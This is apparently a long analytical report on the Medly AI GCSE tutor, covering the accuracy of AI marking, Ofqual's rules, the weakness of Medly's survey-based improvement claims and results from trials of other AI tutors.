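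The best QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at all three universities. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the researchers could not check how closely two lecturers would agree on the same work. Earlier studies of university marking found correlations between human markers of 0.47 to 0.93. The models' rank agreement was within that range at Cambridge, but near the bottom of it or below it at the other two universities.

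All three models also gave marks that were too close to the middle. When lecturers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart. Work that lecturers had marked below 50 got nearly 12 points too many, and first-class work got about 12 too few. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the roughly 19% the researchers would expect if the errors were independent, so averaging their marks didn't reliably help.

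Adding 3.9 points to every mark from Claude to correct the average cut its typical error slightly, from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human ones raised the typical error again, because it magnified each mistake along with the real differences.

AI models could also squeeze the range of marks in GCSE English, giving weak essays too much and strong essays too little. Fox and colleagues reported each model's average bias, which can be zero even when this happens because the errors cancel out. Their QWK of 0.75 makes squeezing as severe as in the worst university cases unlikely, since QWK drops when one marker uses a much narrower range than the other. Milder squeezing would still be a problem for a tutor, because inflated marks might reassure the pupils who most need to improve. Medly could settle the question by publishing its bias separately for low, middle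 and high marks.

University essays are harder to mark from written criteria than most GCSE questions, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Results on computing exams, which have more detailed criteria, look more like Medly's. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038, with two people grading every script. On the computer vision exam, the two graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best model differed from the average of the two graders by 1.64.

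That comparison is easier on the AI than Medly's, as the researchers point out, because averaging two graders' marks cancels some of their errors. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a model exactly as error-prone as one grader would be about 2.3 points from the average, and would appear to beat the humans. Habibullah and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that treated the model as a third grader. Of the six combinations of model and prompt that had matched or beaten the figure of 2.61, three were better than a human grader in this test and three were about equal to one. Fox and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the models with each examiner separately.

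The same study also found that one instruction can make AI marking much worse. The researchers added a short introduction that asked for harsh marking and included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the first exam, 14 of the 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) then marked so badly that the researchers no longer counted their output as usable grading. Three of them gave almost everybody zero. The more expensive commercial models became harsher, but their grading remained usable. On the second exam, seven of the open-weight models improved because they had been too generous before.

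Corsi and colleagues also found milder problems with instructions. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini worse by 1.3 points, and telling them not to bunch their marks in the middle didn't help either. A company therefore has to test even a sensible-looking marking prompt on real answers, and test it again whenever it changes the model. Training may make models less sensitive to instructions. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 graded examples, after which all five were at least as good as a human grader and were mostly unaffected by the harsh instructions. This result is encouraging for Medly, which plans to build its own marking model.

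### What does the exam regulator allow?

Exam boards in England may not let AI decide a mark on its own. Ofqual, which regulates the boards, has held this position since at least 2024 and restated it in January 2026. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), two of its staff wrote that AI is promising for checking human marking and training new markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, says in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", which rules out software.

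Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs the same week that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSE and A-level papers, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported. In *Ofqual boss*, Bauckham (2026) accepted that AI marking appeals to teachers because of their marking workload, but he did not expect it to take over national exams soon. The position seems not to have changed since, as Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) was still citing Ofqual's January working paper in October.

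Williamson argues in that working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, that agreement with human markers can't by itself establish that a mark is valid, so a result like Medly's would not be enough. Software might reach similar totals by rewarding something that tends to accompany good answers, such as length. Without further evidence, she writes, nobody could know whether a model had ignored the second half of an answer. Corsi and colleagues found signs of this problem. The models' combined marks were related to 20 of 33 measured features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, while the lecturers' marks were related to only five.

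Williamson also says that when two people disagree about an answer, it is usually because of a quirk of one of them, whereas a model may differ from people consistently, for example by giving more weight to spelling. A consistent difference would lower marks for some groups of pupils across the whole country, so she wants exam boards to check for it group by group. Medly's paper does not compare results for different groups of pupils, such as those who speak English as an additional language.

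Most of the studies Williamson cites on language models' accuracy tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which much better models have since replaced. Newer results from Medly and Habibullah and colleagues make "nowhere near ready" look too pessimistic about accuracy on short, well-defined questions. Her other requirements apply to any model, though. Pupils can challenge a mark in a real exam, so somebody has to be able to explain why the answer earned it. Pupils might also learn to write in whatever style the software rewards. Meeting these requirements costs money, and Williamson warns that thoroughly checking a general-purpose model could use up much of the savings.

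### Can people check the AI's marks?

Williamson sees two difficulties with the compromise of having AI mark first and a person approve the result. Reviewing every answer properly saves no time, and a reviewer who sees the AI's mark first may be drawn towards it.

An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece gives some idea of the second problem. According to Wonkhe, researchers showed the teachers a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten, and said the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less, and ended up 22% further from the right mark. When it was too generous, teachers corrected it equally well whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI. This kind of checking would be least effective for pupils whose marks were too low.

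Human checking works better if the person marks without seeing the AI's mark. No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes a service for GCSE English mocks that works this way. An AI judges each script as a whole and ranks them. Teachers then use the exam board's mark scheme to mark a sample, about six or seven scripts each, without knowing what the AI decided. The software uses their marks to correct the AI if it is too harsh or too generous, and to convert its ranking into exam marks. If a teacher and the AI disagree widely, a senior marker decides. The company tried this with 14 schools in June and July 2026 and planned to run it with 50 after the October half-term.

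### A practice mark and a grade

Ofqual's rules cover marks that count towards qualifications, so they do not stop Medly from marking practice answers. The difference is sensible because a wrong mark does less harm in practice. If the software wrongly gives a pupil one mark out of two for the highest common factor question, the pupil loses a few minutes on an extra factors question. They can also check the mark scheme, argue with the tutor or ask a teacher. If the same thing happens in a real exam, the pupil may not find out, and a lost grade can mean another year of compulsory English or maths. Williamson expects AI marks to become more acceptable in low-stakes work and wants stronger evidence as the consequences grow.

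For practice, speed can also matter more than precision. A teacher with 30 essays may return them a week later, when the pupil has moved on to another topic. An immediate score that is usually within a mark or two lets the pupil try again while they still remember their reasoning. The results in maths and science are good enough for this, and the English results probably are too, if pupils treat an essay mark as an estimate. Williamson mentions AcaWriter, a classroom writing tool whose feedback includes a reminder that the tool does not understand writing as people do and may be wrong. Medly could similarly show a range, such as 17 to 21 out of 40, instead of a single mark.

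Schools use mock exam marks to predict grades, and may also use them to decide whether to enter a pupil for the Higher or Foundation tier. Pupils may use them to decide which subjects to spend less time on. A consistently harsh or generous marker could affect all of these decisions. Before a school relies on AI marks for mocks, its teachers should mark a sample of the same scripts without seeing the AI's marks.

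## Do pupils who use Medly get better grades?

Many pupils who use Medly probably get better grades in their final exams than in their mocks, but so do many pupils who have never used it. No published evidence shows how much of the improvement comes from the tutor.

### What Medly claims

Medly says that 74% of students who used it for their GCSEs improved by at least one grade, and that 41% improved by two or more. The Next Web reports that both figures, which cover the summer 2025 exams, come from a survey of the company's own users. The 74% figure was on Medly AI's landing page by December 2025.

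Jung put the claim more strongly when he announced the round. Salivio quotes him as saying that most students using Medly "were able to improve by at least an entire grade" in a single exam season. This implies that Medly caused the improvement, but a survey like this can only show that the grades went up.

In the announcement, Medly also reported grade increases for its two best subjects, of 46% in physics and 43% in English literature. But The Next Web noticed that Medly's website gave the 46% figure for English literature instead. One of these is presumably a mistake, and outsiders can't tell which because Medly does not appear to have published the results by subject.

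### What could a 46% rise in grades mean?

Percentages don't suit GCSE grades very well, because moving up one grade is a 50% rise from a 2 to a 3 but a 12.5% rise from an 8 to a 9. If the average physics grade rose by 46%, a group that started on an average of 4 would have finished on 5.8, nearly two grades higher. If Medly meant marks, a pupil who once scored 50 out of 100 would now score 73, and the number of grades gained would depend on the paper's grade boundaries.

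Medly has not said what it measured, but a survey would more naturally produce a share of pupils, so perhaps 46% of those taking physics went up by at least one grade. Medly says physics had the biggest gain, so the share in every other subject would then be no higher than 46%, and the average across all subjects couldn't be 74%. Both figures could be right only if Medly counted pupils as improved when they went up in any one of their subjects. Alternatively, 46% of physics pupils may have gone up by two grades or more, which would fit the overall figure of 41%.

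### Any subject, or each subject?

If Medly did count any subject, the headline figure is much less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a pupil takes five subjects and has a 25% chance of going up a grade in each, independently of the others. The chance of going up in at least one is

1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, or 76%.

The same calculation applies to the second claim. If pupils have a 10% chance of going up two grades in each of five subjects, the chance of doing so in at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%. Medly could have got almost exactly its published figures even if, in each subject, three-quarters of pupils did not improve. A pupil who went up in one subject and down in the other four would still count as a success.

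A pupil's grades in different subjects are not independent, because a pupil who starts working harder in March may well improve in several at once. If all five grades always rose together, the share would stay at 25%. The true share would be somewhere between that and the figure for independent subjects. This problem does not arise if Medly asked about each subject separately or compared pupils' average grades.

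### Improved from what?

Medly does not appear to have published whether the starting grade was a mock result, a teacher's prediction or the grade the pupil remembered when surveyed. The choice makes a large difference.

Most pupils do not beat their teachers' predictions. FFT Education Datalab (2025), a research group that analyses school data, found that 78% of predicted GCSE grades were 4 or above, compared with 74% of actual grades. The share at grade 7 or above was 25% for both. Teachers were too cautious only about grade 9, which they predicted for 4.3% of entries when 5.2% achieved it.

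*The accuracy of forecast grades for OCR GCSEs in June 2014* (Gill and Benton, 2015) examined the individual forecasts that schools sent to OCR before the exams. Tes reports that 42% of those forecasts were higher than the pupil's actual grade and only 14% were lower. If Medly's survey compared results with predictions one subject at a time, an improvement rate of 74% would be very surprising. If it counted pupils who beat their prediction in at least one subject, the rate would be less surprising. A pupil with a 14% chance of beating the forecast in each of nine independent subjects has a 74% chance of doing so at least once. The exact match with Medly's figure is a coincidence, and the number would be lower in practice because a pupil's results in different subjects are related.

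Mock results are much easier to beat. Pupils usually sit mocks months before the real exams, sometimes before they have finished the course. Schools also set their own grade boundaries for mocks, and Tutorful, a tutoring company, says these are often stricter than the real ones. A pupil could then get a higher grade in the real exam with the same number of marks.

Good data on the usual rise from mock to GCSE is hard to find. In *Progress from mock exams to the real GCSEs* (2018), a discussion on the parents' forum Mumsnet, a poster who appears to teach maths agreed that half a grade to a grade was a good rule of thumb in that subject. If no pupil fell and none rose by more than one grade, an average gain of three-quarters of a grade, the middle of that range, would mean that 75% of pupils had improved. One person's opinion about one subject is weak evidence, but it suggests that 74% could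 be fairly ordinary if Medly used mocks, even without the any-subject rule.

Pupils' memory is probably the least reliable source for their starting grades. A pupil who is delighted with a 7 in August may remember being "on a 5" all year, even though their last mock was a 6.

Medly has also not published how many users it surveyed, how many replied or what it asked. If 50 pupils replied, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. With 5,000 replies it would be about one point, but even a large survey can be badly wrong if the people who reply aren't typical of Medly's users.

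### Why the survey can't show that Medly caused the gains

Between the winter mocks and the summer exams, teachers finish the syllabus and most pupils revise harder than at any other time at school, so Medly's users would have improved over those months without the tutor. To estimate the tutor's contribution, Medly would need to know how much similar pupils improved without it, which a survey of users alone can't show.

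The pupils who sign up also differ from those who don't. They want to revise, or have parents who want them to, and their families can spend about £25 a month on Medly. Some have other help as well. In *Medly exams AI GCSE tutor*, a Mumsnet thread started by SevenKingsMustDie (2025), three people, including SevenKingsMustDie, mentioned that their daughters had private maths tutors. If one of those girls goes up a grade in maths, her tutor may have helped more than Medly did.

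Another problem is that exam grades depend partly on luck. FFT Education Datalab (2020) calls awarding grades through exams "an imprecise science" with a fair amount of chance in it. Schools Week cites a 2016 Ofqual study in which nearly half of English literature pupils did not get their "definite" grade, meaning the one a senior examiner's marks would have given them. A pupil with an unusually low mock result will therefore tend to do better next time, whatever they do in between, an effect known as regression to the mean.

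Suppose a pupil of steady ability has a 50% chance of getting a 5 in any physics exam, a 25% chance of a 4 on a bad day and a 25% chance of a 6 on a good day. They get a 4 in their mock and join Medly because of it. Even if they learn nothing more, they have a 75% chance of a higher grade in the summer. If pupils like this one joined regardless of their mock results, only 31% would get a higher grade in the summer than in the mock, and another 31% would get a lower one. How much chance alone makes Medly's users appear to improve therefore depends on how many join because of a disappointing mock. Medly advertises heavily during mock season, so that number may be considerable.

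Finally, happy customers are more likely to answer a survey. Suppose 10,000 pupils used Medly for their GCSEs and half went up a grade. If 15% of those who improved reply, but only 5% of those who didn't, Medly gets 750 replies from pupils who improved and 250 from pupils who didn't. It could then truthfully report that 75% of respondents improved. Pupils who gave up on the app within weeks, as many of Medly's early users did, are probably the least likely to reply.

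All of these problems would tend to inflate the figure, but nobody can say by how much. Medly may still help its users a great deal. It could cheaply improve the evidence by asking similar pupils who hadn't used the product the same questions and publishing both sets of answers. Even much larger figures mean little without a comparison group. For example, Spires (2025), a tutoring company, claims that 97% of its GCSE students improved, by an average of 2.4 grades, but that doesn't show that its tutors are better than Medly.

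### What pupils and parents say

The reviews on Medly's landing page are very positive, but Medly chose which ones to display. One A-level student reports going from 30% to 80% in biology and chemistry exams after about a month. Another reviewer says Medly "has jumped me up multiple grades in every subject". The average score on the page comes from more than 3,400 reviews.

Opinions on Mumsnet were more mixed. SevenKingsMustDie had read Medly's Trustpilot reviews and found them "a mixed bag". One parent whose daughter had subscribed said it was very good for sciences so far and thought it matched the curriculum. Another, whose daughter had tried the demo, liked how it organised revision for someone who lacked confidence and found planning difficult. But she thought pupils already on 7s would be better off with past papers from a rival, Save My Exams. A third user preferred Medly for sciences,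 business and history because it marks the answers.

Maths got the worst reviews. The poster who gave the rule of thumb about mocks, or someone using the same name, tried a demo question on ratios and found the explanations too wordy. This person would have put the numbers in a table and drawn arrows between them. They also deliberately wrote a ratio with a comma instead of a colon, and the tutor replied "good!". Two other people in the discussion advised against using Medly for maths or said their child disliked it. These complaints don't contradict the strong maths results in Medly's marking paper, because the paper didn't test Medly's own tutor.

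The discussion ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so nobody in it could report a summer 2026 grade. Such comments can help judge whether a particular child will like the product, but they can't show its effect on grades.

### Medly's unpublished trial

Medly has also run a randomised controlled trial, which avoids most of the survey's weaknesses. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which pupils get the product. With enough pupils, the two groups should start out with similar motivation, access to private tutors and numbers of unlucky mock results. Both groups then revise for the same exams, and any later difference beyond what chance would produce is probably due to the product.

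The trial tested whether Medly raises attainment in lower-attaining UK schools and involved more than 1,000 pupils. In August 2026 it was complete but unpublished, and Medly does not appear to have released any results since. There is no known public registration of the trial, although a register could list it without naming the company.

A delay of a few months is not suspicious in itself. If the researchers meant to use the 2026 GCSE results, they can't have finished the analysis by 19 August, the day before pupils got their grades. "Complete" may only have meant that the pupils had finished using the software. The trial may have used a different test or taken place in an earlier year. But a longer delay would be harder to excuse, because a company that has not registered its plans can quietly drop a disappointing result.

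Other school trials are listed on ISRCTN, a public register of trials. One entry describes a test of Embedding Formative Assessment, a two-year programme for schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools and planned to take pupils' GCSE results from the National Pupil Database, a government record. The comparison schools carried on as usual and received £300. Those measuring the outcome were not told which group pupils belonged to. Another entry, *A cluster randomised trial evaluating the effectiveness of ED formative assessment programme*, is closer to Medly's case because it describes a trial of a maths platform with Year 11 pupils that used GCSE maths as the outcome.

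A convincing report from Medly would contain at least the following:

| What the report should give | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A dated plan from before the trial | Readers can check that Medly did not choose its measure of success afterwards |
| How chance decided who got Medly | Letting teachers or pupils choose would bring back the differences in motivation |
| What the other group did | Beating an ordinary revision class is harder than beating no extra revision |
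| The test at the end | Official GCSE grades are better evidence than a test built like Medly's own questions |
| Results for everyone assigned to Medly | Leaving out pupils who stopped using it would keep only the keen ones |
| The average difference, with a margin of error | A percentage of pupils who "improved" doesn't show the size of the effect |
| Who analysed the data | An outside evaluator has less reason to favour a good result |

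Some companies in this market already publish much of this information. Eedi, for instance, names the outside evaluator of its two-year maths trial and gives the size of the effect and the probability of getting such a result by chance.

The number of schools in Medly's trial also matters, perhaps more than the number of pupils. If researchers assigned 1,000 pupils individually, half to each group, the margin of error would be about 0.12 standard deviations either way. If they instead assigned 20 whole schools with 50 pupils in each, each extra pupil would add less information, because pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood and so tend to get similar results. If a tenth of the variation in grades lay between schools, the trial would be about as informative as one with 170 pupils assigned individually, and the margin would grow to 0.30. Adjusting for pupils' earlier results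 would narrow both margins.

Eedi cites a benchmark that puts the typical effect in education trials at about 0.10 standard deviations. Medly's trial could miss a real benefit of that size, especially if it assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. A result of "no significant difference" would not show that the tutor is useless, and Medly should publish it anyway.

### How does this compare with other education technology?

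Weak evidence is common in the industry. The DfE funded a pilot called the EdTech Evidence Board, run by the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body for teachers. According to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026), a small number of companies would submit portfolios of evidence between April 2025 and March 2026, and a panel of trained reviewers would judge the portfolios against fixed criteria.

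In September 2026, a month after Medly's announcement, Lucas (2026) reported in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* that many companies make claims about their products but that most of these claims are "impossible to substantiate". The evidence also often failed to address what schools needed. Only a few companies took part, so the findings cannot be applied directly to Medly, but its 74% claim also cannot be substantiated as it stands. To check the figure, a school would need to ask Medly for the survey questions, the number of replies and the starting grades, none of which appears to be public.

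Bett, which runs an education technology show, says the board aims to create a shared understanding of what counts as meaningful evidence, not to accredit products. The board does not give schools a list of approved products, so a school considering Medly still has to assess the company's evidence itself.

Even good average results may not apply to the pupils a school is most worried about. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* describes an analysis of 56 research reviews, only four of which specifically included children with special educational needs and disabilities. Almost none looked at differences by family background. Medly's trial took place in lower-attaining schools, so it could help fill part of that gap, but only if the company reports results for disadvantaged pupils separately. These schools also have pupils from better-off families, who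 could account for most of an average gain.

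## What have trials of other AI tutors found?

AI tutors have raised pupils' scores in several trials, mostly by modest amounts and mostly in lessons with an adult nearby. Grades fell in one university trial. No published trial appears to have compared the exam grades of GCSE pupils who used a tutor like Medly's alone at home with those of similar pupils who didn't.

Researchers usually report a tutor's effect in standard deviations. GCSE grades in a large subject have a standard deviation of very roughly two grades, so an effect of 0.10 is about a fifth of a grade. If every pupil improved by that much, about one in five would go up a grade. For a tutor to lift 74% of its users by a grade, with no help from teachers or ordinary revision, the effect would have to be about 0.37, slightly more than the best result in any of the school trials below.

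### A supervised AI tutor in UK maths lessons

The trial closest to Medly's market took place in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested a version of Google's Gemini model that they had trained for teaching. For seven weeks, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 used Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week in their normal lessons.

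When pupils got a multiple-choice question wrong, the platform showed 91 of them a ready-made hint about the likely misconception and put the other 74 in a text chat. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM. A qualified teacher read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

| What the pupil did next | Ready-made hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a teacher checking |
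|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The evidence for its ten-point lead over the ready-made hints is much stronger.

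The teachers sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. In 3,617 drafts they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pacing was the most common reason for their edits, at 44%. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience, or had understood and wanted to move on. An unsupervised tutor would have sent those messages, and Medly's tutor handles far too many messages for teachers to check each one.

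The trial was also designed to measure only short-term effects. Pupils in the chat group switched between human and AI help from one session to the next, so the researchers could not measure the effect of seven weeks of either. The question on the next topic might come only minutes after the chat. Eedi's questions also suit an AI unusually well, because each wrong option points to a known misconception, which the platform passed to LearnLM. The researchers say their results offer limited evidence about subjects like history or literature, where a tutor has to handle interpretation and argument.

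A second trial should fix some of these problems. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study, again with Google DeepMind, of 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is a standard maths test from another company, Renaissance. One group gets Eedi's ordinary materials, another gets human tutors, and two get an AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor has information only about the current mistake, while in the other it also has the pupil's history. The trial's public registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), gives priority to comparing the two AI versions. With the 1,200 pupils originally planned, the trial would have had a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between them, so it could easily miss a small benefit from personalisation.

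Eedi promised results in summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any. Even good results would not fill the main gap in the evidence, which is whether an AI tutor works without human review, because a human tutor still reviews every AI message.

Eedi's largest published effect comes from a different study, a two-year trial of its whole platform. Eedi reports that pupils finished 0.30 standard deviations ahead, although most of the comparison schools already used another maths platform. That is a strong result for well-organised practice software, but it does not isolate the effect of an AI chat tutor.

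### Maths-Whizz in primary schools

The largest recent English trial tested Maths-Whizz, which adjusts the level, pace and order of maths activities to each child. The software is closer to Medly's topic tracking than to its chat panel. In *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026) studied 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 at 63 primary schools. Only some year groups in each school used the software. Pupils assigned to Maths-Whizz made one extra month's progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two.

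The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, commissioned the evaluation and now recommends the programme, a status it has given to only about a tenth of the programmes it has tested. The modest gain came from an average of 32 minutes a week on the software, well short of the 45 to 60 minutes the schools were aiming for. The pupils were six to ten years old, though, much younger than those revising for GCSEs.

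"Months of progress" are hard to compare across studies because organisations convert effect sizes into months differently. Eedi uses the foundation's scale, on which one month is a small effect, and equates its 0.30 standard deviations to about four months. In a study of a maths tutor called Goblins, the American research organisation Accelerate equates 0.11 standard deviations to about three months. Comparing only the months would make Goblins seem nearly as effective as Eedi.

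### Two years of Khan Academy's tutor in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports what the researchers believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools. It covered 18 middle schools in one Tennessee district over two school years. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily catch-up sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose year groups to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other year groups carried on as before, which in 14 of the 18 schools included using other practice software.

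Maths scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. These averages include pupils who had left the catch-up sessions, often because they had improved. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a pupil who took part for the whole second year. Khan prefers this estimate in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded Khan Academy, but notes that it had no part in designing or running the study. The estimate is fair for a pupil who attends, and at roughly $15 per pupil per year the programme looks like good value.

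It is much less clear that the AI contributed anything. Oreopoulos and Low found the gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without a chatbot, possibly because pupils made little use of Khanmigo. In the message records, almost every pupil (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils' use did not detectably change.

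These pupils had not asked for a tutor, whereas Medly's users choose to sign up and some of them pay. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" as a good tutor for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. Medly may well attract more keen students, but it probably attracts plenty of less keen ones too, because so many of its early users soon stopped using it.

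Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor in the same district under tighter conditions in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. They gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a session of maths practice, with or without AI help, and tested them a week later. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get the next question right during practice, but the benefit a week later was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The first Eedi trial's best result was also on the next question, so it may not reflect lasting learning.

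### Larger gains in West Africa

Google's Gemini tutor did better in Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained the most. Oreopoulos and Low report that Henkel and colleagues (2024) found a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations in eleven Ghanaian schools where pupils had two sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor that works over WhatsApp.

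An evaluator might fairly doubt that gains would be that large in Britain, because the effect depends heavily on what the tutor replaces. Oreopoulos and Low note that older practice software also had its largest effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. A British pupil in Year 11 has a specialist teacher for most subjects and a large supply of past papers, mark schemes and videos, so a new tutor has to offer something beyond these. Both African programmes also ran on a schedule set by adults, which a revision app can't provide.

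### Does choosing the right problem help?

Medly's software chooses what a pupil should practise next, and a 2026 trial in Taiwan tested this kind of feature almost in isolation. All the students were learning the programming language Python with the same AI tutor, built on the language model GPT-4o. For some, software chose each problem based on how they were doing, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The personalised group finished 0.15 standard deviations ahead. Because both groups had the AI tutor, the trial didn't measure the effect of the tutor itself.

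The Hechinger Report adds that the students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their university applications. Many had highly educated parents and some coding experience. They are probably fairly similar to Medly's keener users, but not to disengaged 15-year-olds.

### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing a thinking task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. It can help, as when a pupil uses a calculator for the arithmetic in a physics problem and has more attention left for the physics. It becomes a problem when the tool does the part the pupil is trying to learn. If the chemistry pupil from earlier pastes the whole concentration question into a chatbot and copies down 0.40, the homework is right but the pupil still cannot convert cubic centimetres.

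Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 with high-school maths students in Turkey. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. Eedi adds that they did significantly worse than students who had never had AI. Pupils may not notice this harm, because practice seems to be going well. Students using a second version of the chatbot, which gave only tutor-style guidance, avoided the harm. That is good news for tutors that give hints, but it doesn't show that their users learn more than students with a textbook.

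GPT-4 is now a very old model, and newer ones explain things better and make fewer mistakes. I doubt this removes the problem, because a more accurate chatbot makes it even easier for students to avoid doing the work.

Later studies generally fit the same pattern. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students did better on maths practice, programming and writing while they had the AI, but the results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Tools that gave step-by-step guidance looked more promising than general chatbots.

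In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly gave 334 university students either a textbook alone or a textbook with an AI tutor to prepare for an exam. Some of those with the tutor had to read alone first. The study found that the tutor improved learning and that students did not read less. Preparing for an exam from a text is quite like GCSE revision, but these were university students with a reward for doing well.

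### Why did grades fall at an American university?

The worst result comes from the University of Maryland. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, followed 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly selected which of 30 instructors would add a GPT-4o assistant to their course website. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker. Participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions was also 0.90 standard deviations lower.

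At first sight, students' use of the assistant looks like large-scale cognitive offloading. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Among students with access, those who used the assistant were also more likely to say they now asked their instructors fewer questions.

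But few students used the assistant. In the critique *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) notes that, according to the paper, only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so just once. If those users accounted for the whole fall, each would have had to drop by two to two and a half standard deviations, enough to take an average student close to the bottom of the year, which is implausible. Either the assistant changed courses in a way that also affected students who never opened it, or much of the difference has another cause. With only 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders in the wrong group could shift the average considerably.

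The assistant was barely a tutor in any case, because by default it answered questions directly. It had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. The trial is a reasonable warning against adding a chatbot to a course and assuming it will help, but it is very weak evidence about a tutor like Medly's, which appears to hold back the answer by default.

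### What do the reviews conclude?

The most useful review for judging Medly sorts tutoring by how much a person is involved. It is the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), which a Stanford University centre published in August. Its ratings run as follows:

| Kind of tutoring | The review's verdict |
|---|---|
| A human tutor without AI | Robust evidence, highly effective |
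| A human tutor with AI help behind the scenes | Early evidence, possibly as effective or better |
| An AI tutor with a person overseeing it | Early evidence, depends on how schools use it |
| An AI tutor alone | Early evidence, unknown effectiveness |

The best-supported use of AI is helping a human tutor. The review's main example is Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to tutors what to say next during an online session. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic, and the gain was nine points for students of lower-rated tutors. Medly belongs in the bottom row of the table when a pupil uses it without a teacher.

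The centre promotes intensive human tutoring, and its definition of good tutoring starts from a live human tutor, so AI-only products were unlikely to rank highest. Still, the gaps it identifies are real. It cites two trials with American primary-school children in which 40% to 47% of those left to work independently never used the AI reading platform. Average use in the two school districts was 2.18 and 5.23 minutes a week, against a recommended 30, K-12 Dive reports. Adding a human tutor raised average use by one minute in one district and 4.4 minutes in the other, and reading scores did not improve.

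Good studies are now appearing much faster. In November 2026, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), an update of Fesler and colleagues' review, counted 52 studies with causal evidence, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies tested tools for pupils in American schools, which none of the earlier 20 had done. The conclusions have not become much more positive. That same month, Meltzer's *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (2026) reported that research showed some benefits for teachers and limited benefits for students.

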